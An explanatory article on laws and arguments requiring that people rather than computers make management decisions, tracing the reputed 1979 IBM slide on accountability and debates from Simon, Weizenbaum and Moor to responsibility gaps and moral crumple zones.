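# Laws and policies requiring that people, not computers, make management decisions

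## The 1979 IBM sentence and the kinds of rule it stands for

Many governments and organisations have rules that reserve certain decisions for people rather than computers. Most of these are decisions that an organisation makes about a person, such as dismissing a worker or refusing a benefit. France passed a law on this in 1978. The European Union later included similar rules in its data protection law and its law on platform work (work that people get through an app, such as driving or delivery). A recent American example is California's 2026 legislation on automated firing. The rules share an aim but forbid different things, so a decision that satisfies one can break another.

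The best-known statement of the idea is a page reportedly from a 1979 internal training at IBM. Its two lines, in capital letters, read "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Philosophers and programmers still argue over whether the second line follows from the first.

### Where the page comes from

The evidence for the page is a photograph. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected what its owner and others had written about it. He believes it first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet from the account @bumblebike. A blog post, *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), dates the tweet to 17 February. The person behind the account later confirmed that the page came from internal training in 1979.

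In June 2024 Willison asked on Twitter whether anyone knew more. Jonty Wareing, who had already written to IBM, replied that someone had found the page while going through their father's work documents and that a flood had since destroyed it. Werdmuller (2024) recorded the exchange at the time in a post with the same title as Willison's. The @bumblebike account had described the loss in December 2021. The flood, in 2019, destroyed the page and most of the owner's other belongings. An enquiry at a retirees' club had been little help because almost nobody of the right age was left.

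IBM could not find the presentation either. Max Campbell, of the reference desk at the company's corporate archives, wrote to Wareing that he had searched several times but had very little information to go on. Wareing understood that branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. If so, the failed search is only weak evidence that the presentation never existed.

The page's authenticity is therefore unproven. The case for it rests on one image and the word of the account that posted it, and nobody in these exchanges produced a second copy or a colleague who remembered the training. Mirrored text shows through from behind the two lines, and readers who reversed the picture have transcribed parts of it, including an entry that gives the computer's accountability as none. This text fits a real handout better than a one-line hoax, but it doesn't establish the date or the company.

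Later writers have often been more certain than this. Thingelstad (2025), in another post with the same title, wrote that Willison had tracked the page down to a training manual from 1979. Willison had reported only what the poster said about an internal training, and did not mention a manual. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, opens with the sentence and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The article is weak corroboration because it cites no document and the company's archivist could not find one.

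The wording also varies. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* uses "responsible" instead of "accountable" when describing the photograph. A paper on computer security, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), drops the word "held" and credits a 1970s manual. Without "held", the sentence could be about the computer itself rather than about what other people can do to it. Williamson (2025), in *Machines Know But Don't Care*, presents a different sentence as a direct quotation from 1979. It begins "No computer should ever be given the power of making a management decision" and puts the reason second. An anonymous blog post, *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, openly rewrites the ending as "therefore all computer decisions are management decisions", which makes managers answerable for whatever their computers do but forbids nothing.

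An advertisement is better evidence of what IBM told the public in those years. In *Motto Origin*, posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Morris (2025) found the slogan "Machines should work. People should think." in an IBM advertisement, apparently from 1967, and in the minutes of a February 1968 meeting. The slogan divides work between people and machines much as the photographed page does, and is about a decade older. It doesn't mention accountability, which the page, if genuine, gives as the reason for that division.

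### Decisions, managers and accountability

A decision here means a choice that settles what will happen. A computer's score or warning becomes part of a decision only when a person or another program acts on it.

A *management decision* is a choice, made with authority over an organisation's people, money or aims, that someone has to answer for. This authority is usually delegated. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a study of corporate law, explains that owners give managers control over production and distribution because managers can adapt to unexpected events. An owner could order a manager to buy materials at the lowest price by a certain date, but thousands of other factors can turn a well-timed purchase into a loss, so the manager gets some discretion. Delegation is worth less when the terms of a decision are computable, because the owner can work out the best choice directly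 or have a machine do so continuously.

Public bodies also make management decisions in this sense. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, the computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz (1977) observed that elected officials, like entrepreneurs before them, had delegated authority to professional managers. An official who refuses someone a benefit uses delegated authority much as a manager does when dismissing a worker.

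*Accountability* for a decision means having to explain it and being open to sanction for it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze illustrates this with a bank loan in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. An applicant who is refused can ask the financial adviser for reasons. If the reasons are poor, the applicant can object to the adviser, or go to a supervisor or a regulator, who can correct the mistake and punish misconduct. With a computer system, there may be no reasons to ask for, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Goetze's argument applies even to the most accurate system, because it will still make some errors and someone needs to answer for them. Masley disputes this framing in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that people who repeat the IBM line really mean that a computer can't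 suffer social punishment, and he regards such punishment as only a means to a goal.

The change is perhaps sharper in government. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) points out that citizens and courts used to be able to find the exact official behind an administrative act fairly easily, but may not be able to when some algorithms are involved.

The remaining term, *solely automated decision*, means a decision reached with no human involvement that could change its outcome. A clerk who prints and posts a dismissal letter is involved but has no power over the result, so the decision is still solely automated. It is no longer solely automated if the clerk can open the file, disagree and stop the letter. The difficult cases are those where a person has the power to refuse but never really uses it. This is usually called *rubber-stamping*, human approval given without real examination.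 Any rule about computers and decisions has to settle whether rubber-stamping counts as human involvement.

### One dismissal under four kinds of rule

An invented case helps show how the rules differ. A warehouse uses attendance software that recommends dismissing any worker who misses more than eight shifts in a year. The software flags a woman with nine absences. Three of them fell during protected leave, which the law forbids an employer to count against a worker, but the software counted them because the leave records are in a separate system. A manager clicks "approve" after ten seconds, and the woman loses her job, which she would have kept if the software had counted only the other six absences.

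The law on protected leave probably already gives her a claim. A rule about computers might add some control over how the employer reached the decision, or a clearer answer to whose mistake it was. Blame is hard to assign because a developer wrote software that treats every missed shift alike, somebody in the personnel department didn't connect the leave records to it, and the manager didn't check. The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), it is one of four barriers to accountability that she identified in 1996, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

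Goetze sets out the two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility. The person must have had control over the act and must have been in a position to know what they were doing. These conditions divide the blame awkwardly between the manager and the developer. The manager had control, since he could have refused, but he did not know about the leave, although he could have found out. The developer may have known that the software ignored leave, but had no say over this particular dismissal.

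A **sole-reliance ban** forbids basing a decision only on a computer's output. The French law of 1978 contained one. To comply, the employer would need some ground for the dismissal besides the flag, such as the leave records or a conversation with the worker. The manager consulted nothing else, so on one reading the dismissal rested on the flag alone and the employer broke the ban. The employer would reply that a person with the power to refuse made the decision, so it did not rest on the computer alone. The outcome depends on the wording of the ban and on how much a court expects of the manager.

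If the worker wins, the employer is held responsible for how it made the decision. It would have broken the ban even if all nine absences had been ordinary ones. A manager who spent an hour on the file, misread the dates of her leave and dismissed her would have complied with the ban, though her dismissal would be just as wrong.

A **reservation rule** requires a human being, or a person with a stated qualification, to take the decision. A decision can break this rule without breaking a sole-reliance ban, or the reverse. Suppose the software combined its own count with a supervisor's written report and then sent the dismissal letter without asking anyone. That would break a reservation rule because no person took the decision, but arguably not a sole-reliance ban, because the decision rested on more than a computer's output. The ten-second click is the opposite case, since a person was involved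 but the decision rested only on the flag. Read literally, a reservation rule allows the click, but if "taking" a decision includes weighing it, ten seconds is hardly enough.

Under this kind of rule, the manager answers for the error, at least to his own superiors, and the employer answers to the worker for what the manager did. The manager can't say that the software decided. The second line of the IBM page comes closest to a reservation rule, since it bars the computer from making the decision however good the grounds are. Some proposals would add a written record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions to release advanced AI models, proposes a record made before anyone acts, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. In the warehouse case, the record would contain only a flag from the software and the manager's name, with no challenge from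 anyone.

A **review right** protects the worker only after the dismissal, by letting her have a human re-examine the decision. The employer may leave the software and the click unchanged, provided that the worker learns of the decision and can reach a reviewer who has the power to reinstate her. The right could help her a lot in this case, because the attendance software had no input for protected leave, while a reviewer can consider it once she points out the error, which takes one sentence. Goetze gives a similar example from lending, where an applicant might be a student who qualifies for better terms, but a program that has no input for student status cannot take it into account.

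A right to review helps her only if she asks for it. She may not know that the software counted her leave, and she will probably be out of work when she makes the request. If she doesn't ask, the error stands and nobody has to explain it. A reviewer would answer for the second decision, but a review right alone can get the first one corrected without making anyone answer for it.

An **attribution rule** lets the computer decide and treats the result as the act of a named person or body, so the manager's click is unnecessary. If the rule names the employer, the dismissal is the employer's act, just as if a director had signed the letter. This solves the problem of many hands for the worker, who need not find out whether the developer, the personnel department or the manager went wrong. The employer may still argue with its software supplier about who pays. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs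 for Penetration-Testing* mentions a roughly similar real precedent, in which a company was liable for advice that its chatbot had given.

Under an attribution rule, nobody has to look at the file before the dismissal letter goes out. The employer has a reason to check because it may have to pay for its mistakes, but that reason is weak if few dismissed workers complain. The rule still addresses the worry about accountability. In IBM's *The ethicist's rule*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, takes a similar view of her own use of chatbots. She lets them help with lectures and drafts, and holds that "the only accountable entity is the human being". Someone who thinks this way can accept the first line of the 1979 page and reject the second, because a computer that cannot answer for a decision may still make it if a person or a company has to answer instead.

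## 1958 to 1979: routine work for programs, judgement for managers

The two lines of the IBM page contain no test for distinguishing management decisions from others. By 1979, writers on business computing had been proposing such tests for about twenty years. The usual test was how routine a decision was. Programs could make routine decisions, and managers would keep those that required judgement.

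In "Management in the 1980's", a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler expected computers and the new mathematical methods of management to change the structure of most corporations and the role of top executives, and to reduce the number of middle managers. The forecast depends on the assumption that middle managers spent much of their day on decisions regular enough to write down as rules.

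It is unclear whether the forecast came true. According to *Middle Management Downsizing*, a much later article in *Management Science*, nearly all Fortune 1000 companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and some people blamed information technology. Earlier research had indicated that the technology increased middle management, and thirty years of studies had produced inconsistent findings. Headcounts are also a poor guide to who makes which decisions, since a company can automate part of a manager's job and give the manager other work.

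### Programmed and structured decisions

Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and artificial intelligence, supplied the terms for distinguishing routine decisions from those that need judgement in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He called a decision *programmed* to the extent that it is repetitive and has a definite procedure, so that nobody has to work it out afresh each time. *Nonprogrammed* decisions are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon treated the two as ends of a continuum.

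He gave three reasons why a decision might have no ready method. The problem may be new, its nature may be elusive or complex, or it may be so important that it "deserves a custom-tailored treatment". Importance is a different kind of reason from the other two, because a decision can be important even when everybody knows how to make it. Novelty and complexity describe what people don't yet know how to do, and research can remove them.

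In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) turned Simon's continuum into a planning tool, usually known as the Gorry and Scott Morton framework. They complained that computers had been spreading through industry for fifteen years, but very few of the resulting systems had much effect on how managers made decisions. They replaced "programmed" with "structured" because they wanted a term that depended less on the computer and more on the nature of the problem.

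They judged how structured a decision is by splitting it into three phases that Simon had described. *Intelligence* means finding out that a decision is needed, *design* means working out possible responses, and *choice* means picking one. If someone can write rules for all three phases, the decision is fully structured and a computer can handle it. If one or two phases can't be reduced to rules, the decision is *semi-structured*. For example, a problem may be hard to find but easy to solve, so a person at a terminal could look for it and the computer could do the rest. If no phase can be reduced to rules, the decision is *unstructured*, and a computer can only supply data and display it usefully.

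Gorry and Morton crossed this scale with a classification by Robert Anthony of Harvard, who sorted managerial work by its purpose. *Operational control* makes sure that specific tasks get done, *management control* makes sure that the organisation uses its resources well, and *strategic planning* sets its aims. Their examples included these:

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
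|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Handling a customer's order; reordering stock | Analysing departures from a budget; short-term forecasting | Choosing the mix of ships in a tanker fleet; locating a factory |
| **Unstructured** | Assigning jobs to machines in a workshop; controlling the cost and timing of a project | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Mergers and acquisitions; new products |

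Gorry and Morton thought that models would probably determine where a factory was built, even though its location can matter to a whole town. Assigning jobs to machines was unstructured because nobody had a good model for it. A company that gave every structured decision to a computer and every unstructured one to a person would therefore use a computer to choose the factory's site but have a supervisor assign jobs to machines.

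### A reorder rule with numbers

Their clearest example is reordering stock. They wrote that in most organisations a well-paid middle manager used to make this decision, and that its quality could make a big difference to profits. By 1971, a formula reordered standard items better, on average, than most people did.

Suppose a wholesaler sells an average of 40 pumps per working day and its supplier delivers five working days after an order. The wholesaler can expect to sell 40 × 5 = 200 pumps during the wait. Daily sales vary, so the manager adds a safety margin of 60. The rule is then to reorder when the pumps on the shelf, plus any already on order, fall below 260.

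The size of each order comes from the economic order quantity formula, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods. If *D* is the number of pumps sold in a year, *S* the cost of placing one order and *H* the cost of storing one pump for a year, the cheapest order size is √(2*DS*/*H*). With sales of 10,000 pumps a year, $50 per order and $4 per stored pump, the formula gives √(2 × 10,000 × 50 / 4) = √250,000 = 500 pumps.

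One evening the shelf holds 290 pumps, with none on order, and the program does nothing. The next day customers buy 35. That leaves 255, so the program orders 500 more. If sales then run at the average, 55 pumps are left when the delivery arrives. The pumps run out before then only if customers buy more than 51 a day.

The manager made the management decision earlier, when adopting the rule, and on the day of the order the program only applied it to the current stock. Storing 60 extra pumps all year costs $240, and the manager judged this worth paying to avoid turning customers away. A manager with more patient customers might have chosen a margin of 20.

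The distinction between deciding and executing is much older than computers and doesn't depend on them, since a clerk could apply the same rule from a printed card. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, retells a story from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. The French mathematician Prony came across Adam Smith's account of the division of labour and realised that he could divide up the work of calculating logarithm tables in the same way. Babbage thought that dividing mental work like this spared accomplished mathematicians the lowest kinds of arithmetic.

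*Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a commentary in *Management Science* from the late 1960s, says that it will, as far as automation means systems planning, new machines or mathematical techniques. It lists separately the idea that "all decisions can be made in advance", a phrase that describes rules like the wholesaler's well. The wholesaler has made one decision in advance, and the arrangement works as long as the future resembles what the manager had in mind.

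Gorry and Morton attached conditions of this kind to their example. People must know the costs and have an accurate figure for demand, and delivery times must be very predictable. Suppose the supplier's factory floods on the day of the order and the pumps will take fifteen working days to arrive. Customers will want about 600 pumps in that time, but the 255 on the shelf will last just over six days. The program still counts the 500 overdue pumps as on order, so its total never falls below 260 and it orders nothing, even when the shelf is empty.

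Someone has to notice this and choose between options the formula has no terms for. The manager could pay a second supplier a higher price, or keep the last pumps for the customers who need them most. Choosing which regular customer goes without is a management decision, and that customer may well ask for an explanation.

Afterwards the company could write another rule that sends an order to the second supplier whenever a delivery is two days late. A manager would then not have to deal with the next flood unless it hit both suppliers. Gorry and Morton expected computing to develop this way. As people understood a decision better, they could move it into the structured half and let the system handle it. Gorry and Morton didn't expect managers to run out of work, because for every problem solved there were ten more to turn to.

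### What the trade press expected in 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 a special edition of Datamation (1979), an American trade magazine about corporate computing, looked ahead to the 1980s. Its contents page introduced an article on the automated office by claiming that the issues for management had moved "decisively past whether, to when and how". Another article compared IBM's largest mainframe, which performed 5 million instructions per second and took up cubic yards, with a machine IBM had postulated for the late 1980s. That machine would perform 70 million instructions per second and fit in a six-inch cube.

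Becky Barna, who edited the edition, was sure that the technology would arrive but doubted whether management could exploit it. She called data processing "only one of the tools" that let a corporation function. She also reported a survey of 1,054 data-processing professionals by the consultancy Deutsch, Shea & Evans, in which only 53% thought that their company's management adequately appreciated their department's contribution. A common complaint was that top management left data-processing departments out of major decisions. Barna proposed promoting data-processing managers into top management, or at least involving them at the start of corporate decisions, but did not suggest handing any of those decisions to computers.

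A few months later, Dick H. Brandon went further in the readers' forum of Datamation (1980), predicting that management information systems would gradually eliminate middle management. In 1958, Leavitt and Whisler had made a similar forecast for the 1980s. The same issue of Datamation carried a news item headed "Sweden fears dp [data processing] reliance".

Two issues of one magazine are weak evidence of what managers in general believed, especially since many of its readers worked with computers. But the idea of the computer as a tool, which Barna described, and as a replacement, which Brandon predicted, were both familiar by the time of the IBM page. A trainer who told managers in 1979 that a computer must never make their decisions would have been taking a side in an ongoing debate.

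### Boundaries drawn by ability and by consequence

Simon expected computers to exercise judgement too. In 1958 he and Allen Newell wrote in *Operations Research* that research on human problem solving was about to bring computers to "the very core of managerial activity", including judgement and intuition. His 1960 book reappeared as *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), and in a revised edition under the original title in 1977. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg traces his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to his own *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977).

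Simon was more cautious in a 1960 chapter, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He tried to picture the economy of 1985 by asking where people would keep a *comparative advantage*, the economist's term for being relatively better at a task. Even if a machine outperforms people at two tasks, it can make sense to give people the one where the machine's lead is smaller. Simon wrote that people had already lost most of their advantage as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive operations. They kept it in flexible general problem solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in their legs, which could carry these abilities over rough ground.

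Langlois judged in 2002 that these predictions had held up remarkably well. He expected people to go on handling ambiguity and surprise, because it would remain economical to build machines that were good at narrow tasks and little else. General-purpose language models have since made that expectation look much weaker. Simon's list covers only what people are good at, not who should be accountable for a decision, and any of the advantages on it could shrink.

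This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the distinction into a rule. If a 1955 law had required a person to make every decision that needs judgement, it would at first have covered decisions about the wholesaler's pumps, but by 1971 it would have stopped covering them without being amended. German law on official decisions uses a somewhat similar boundary, between cases that leave an official some discretion and cases that do not.

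*What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pointed to a different basis for the choice. It predicted that as people solved the technical problems of programming, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences of the change". A boundary based on how a decision affects a person would not move as machines improved, because a dismissed worker loses her income however good the software is. Lawmakers would still have to say how serious the effect must be before a human has to decide, and the boundary could exclude a machine that decided better than the manager.

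Simon's definition mentioned consequences, but he was writing about an organisation's decisions, and a decision can matter far more to the person affected than to the organisation. A company with thousands of staff may find dismissing one warehouse worker as routine as ordering pumps, though the dismissal may matter more to her than any other decision anyone makes that year.

The evidence for automating stock decisions also applies poorly to decisions about people. The reorder formula beat most human decision makers on average, which was enough for the wholesaler because it bears every error itself and savings on one item offset losses on another. A worker whom the software wrongly selects for dismissal does not benefit from its being right about her colleagues.

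The idea that managers decide when they adopt a rule also has a problem here, because the second line of the IBM page would then forbid almost nothing. If the warehouse's attendance software dismissed workers without a manager clicking "approve", somebody with authority would still have chosen the limit of eight missed shifts. The company could call that choice the management decision and maintain that no computer had ever made one, even if the software dismissed everyone on the list.

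The person who chose the number may never have considered the people it would affect. Suppose the company applies the rule to 20,000 workers and the software selects 2% of them in a year, which is 400 people. If a tenth of these were selected only because the software counted protected leave, 40 people lose their jobs unlawfully. Whoever set the number at eight was probably thinking of workers who don't turn up. That person authorised the 40 dismissals without having thought about any of them, and so arguably fails the knowledge condition for moral responsibility.

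Nobody foresaw the flood at the pump factory either, but an empty shelf made it obvious within days. Nothing similar draws attention to the 40 dismissals. The company sees fewer absences the following year and may conclude that the rule is working.

A written rule is easier to correct than 40 managers who each misread a file, because one correction fixes it for everyone. The company could also test the rule on last year's records before adopting it. The test would show how many people the rule selects, but someone would notice the leave problem only if they thought to check the list against the leave records.

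## Must not or cannot: the argument from the 1970s onwards

Simon and most of the writers who followed him asked which decisions a computer could handle. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher James Moor asked whether people should keep some decisions from computers even if computers could handle them. The IBM page mixes the two questions, since its first line is about what can never happen and its second is about what must never happen.

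Anyone who says that a computer *must not* dismiss workers assumes that it could, since there would otherwise be nothing to forbid. *Cannot* is more ambiguous. It may mean that a computer lacks the ability, because it would pick the wrong people or because what it does is too mechanical to count as deciding. It may mean that a computer can't bear blame or punishment. Or it may mean that a computer lacks the legal power to end anyone's employment, even if it sends a dismissal letter.

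A clerk in the warehouse's personnel department may know better than anyone which workers are unreliable, and the company can discipline her for a careless recommendation. But she can't dismiss anyone unless the company has given her the authority. A new manager has that authority on the first morning, before learning anything about the workers. Evidence that software is good at choosing whom to dismiss therefore bears only on its ability, not on who is accountable for the choice or whether the dismissal letter has any legal effect.

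### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. ELIZA carried on a typed conversation, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in each sentence and built a reply around them. If the user wrote "everybody", it might ask who in particular the user was thinking of. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how startled Weizenbaum was when people quickly became emotionally involved with ELIZA.

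In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might even be correct. He objected that computers "ought not be given such tasks", because they would always reach their decisions on bases that no human being should accept. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage at length.

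According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished *deciding*, a kind of calculation that people can program, from *choosing*, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion. In these terms, a computer can decide whom to dismiss by calculation, but it can't choose whom to dismiss because it lacks judgement.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book's main theme to an informal argument:

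1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion that computers must not make management decisions depends on the second premise, which is a claim about what computers cannot do. If a computer could one day understand what losing a job means to a worker, the argument in this form would fail.

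Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on two well-known expert programs, thought the first premise was hard to apply. He pointed out that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. The same can be true at work. Employees facing redundancies may prefer a rule based strictly on length of service, because a manager who knows them as whole persons may favour friends.

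He also warned that the argument, taken to its extreme, would imply that even the worst human decision maker is better qualified than any program. He found a more useful standard in Weizenbaum's book, though Weizenbaum had stated it only indirectly. By that standard, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. The warehouse manager could override the attendance software, but he didn't know how it counted absences and showed little willingness to find out.

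Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom depends on the state of technology. He wrote that since "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" allows for the possibility of a wise computer later. His other objection would still apply to such a computer, because he thought that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on bases he considered unacceptable. Lawmakers who relied on the argument about wisdom would have to review their ban as computers improved. Those who relied on the other objection would not, but they would have to explain what was wrong with the bases.

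### Moor's reply

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, began by arguing that computers do make decisions. In a narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, which people can do by flipping a coin. In a broad sense, it includes investigating the options and weighing them. Moor thought A. L. Samuel's checkers program decided in the broad sense. Exploring every line of play would have meant about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. The score was a weighted combination of board features, and the program adjusted the weights as it gained experience. It eventually beat a human champion.

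Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which meant being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to do so. Moor thought that anyone who said the user decides and the computer is only an instrument was confusing the two. The public uses a president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way, and Moor wanted them to recognise that they were delegating control.

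Moor thought that evidence should settle how well a computer makes decisions. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, the record of past decisions is usually enough. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether he can explain why. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading students, nobody can simply count the correct decisions, so the justifications matter more.

He thought computers could offer those too. MYCIN, one of the programs Buchanan had worked on, advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

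Moor used this account of evidence against Weizenbaum, who had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture. Moor replied that outsiders may lack information but can be perfectly competent once informed, and that a computer that never has an infection may still know how to treat one. He also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a computer could offer, these might turn out to be outstanding. If he meant the computer's internal workings, Moor pointed out that people regularly judge one another competent while knowing very little about each other's internal workings.

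The point about justifications is less secure now than it was in 1979. MYCIN's rules produced its advice, so a doctor who read them saw the real basis for it. But *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as facts or rules, so people have to infer its knowledge from how it behaves in tests. Such a program could produce an excellent justification that had little to do with how it reached the decision.

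Moor then rejected three general prohibitions that he had at first found plausible. The first would bar computers from any decision that people want to make, but a computer that diagnosed illness far better than doctors could save enough lives to outweigh the pleasure of deciding. The second would bar them from any decision that people make more competently, but some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it may justify a loss of competence. The third would forbid any computer decision that people can't override. Moor imagined computers that drove cars much more safely than people did, and accidents that rose sharply whenever passengers intervened. There would then be a persuasive moral case for stopping passengers from intervening, which directly contradicts Buchanan's standard for managers.

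Moor's one remaining prohibition was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them, because there are no further goals by which anyone could evaluate the answer. He admitted that this would not limit computers very much. Under this rule, the warehouse could let software choose whom to dismiss, provided that people had set the software's aims and tested its competence.

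Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that even this one prohibition is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. For example, the attendance software counts every missed shift alike, which ranks attendance above any reason a worker might have for being away, even though it looks like a technical choice. Nobody at the warehouse discussed that priority. If a program had learned it from old personnel files, a computer would have set it.

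### The premise that the IBM page leaves out

Moor agreed with the first line of the IBM page. The computers he had in mind were not persons, so they could cause an outcome without being legally or morally responsible for it. "One cannot sue a computer", he wrote. He inferred that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how a computer's competence has been demonstrated and why it is better to use the computer than a person. He did not infer that computers must never make important decisions.

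The page needs another premise to reach its stricter conclusion. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The page omits the second premise, which isn't true of decisions in general. Jurors and voters make important decisions, and usually nobody can demand their reasons or punish them for choosing badly. The premise is more plausible for managers because they use authority that belongs to someone else, who will want to know how they used it.

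A weaker premise, that someone must be accountable for every management decision, would address the same worry. The conclusion would not follow from it, since a computer could decide and the company that installed it could answer for the decision. The argument on the page works only if whoever answers for a decision must also have made it.

The premise about computers is also less simple than it looks, because MYCIN could already explain its advice, which is part of being accountable. But the prospect of the company switching it off or rewriting it doesn't make a program like the warehouse's more careful.

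The usual objection to the page is that whoever deploys the machine is accountable for it. Inverting the sentence to say that all computer decisions are management decisions makes this objection a rule. *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability* compares the manager's position to responsibility for a human subordinate. Moor described a case in which this view helps. A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. In a firm of 500, managers would have decided to lay off 100 people and to choose them by seniority, and the computer would have sorted the list.

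Taken literally, though, the inversion also covers the wholesaler's pump orders. Anyone who accepted both it and the second line of the original would have to stop computers from deciding anything.

It also leaves open what the manager answers for. One question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is whether letting a computer make decisions is negligent. If the manager answers only for negligence, careful testing before installation may be a complete defence, leaving a worker whom the software wrongly selects with no claim on that ground. If the manager answers for every result, the worker has a claim, but the manager may have to pay for a mistake that no reasonable test would have found.

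### Blame without control

Matthias argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do, because nobody meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge. With ordinary products, the operating instructions, written or not, provide the necessary knowledge. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

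A machine that keeps learning after delivery doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The error is not an ordinary defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*. Society had to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or deal with the gap.

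The warehouse's attendance software creates no responsibility gap, since it applies a fixed rule that anybody could have inspected. The employer might replace it with a program that learns from past dismissals, and the new program might start selecting people who are often absent on Mondays. The employer could not have predicted that pattern, but it knew the program would act on patterns nobody had chosen and still used it to make decisions about people's jobs. That seems enough to make the employer responsible. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of their dangers.

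His claim that people can't do without these machines is weaker here too. He was thinking of planetary exploration, traffic control and the diagnosis of lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. Having an expert check each diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but a place with such an expert wouldn't need the machine. A company already has managers who can decide on dismissals. When people can easily do without the machine, the responsibility gap is a reason to obey the second line of the IBM page.

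When it is unclear who is responsible for an automated system's failure, people may blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who had limited control over such a system but takes the blame when it fails, so that the system itself appears sound. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room lacked direct indicators for some of the water levels. Misled by the readings they had, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had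 known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

She found a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot could no longer work as designed, and control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. The French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

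Elish's clearest parallel with office supervision is the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the employee. According to the official investigation's preliminary report, the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and software that might have braked automatically was disabled.

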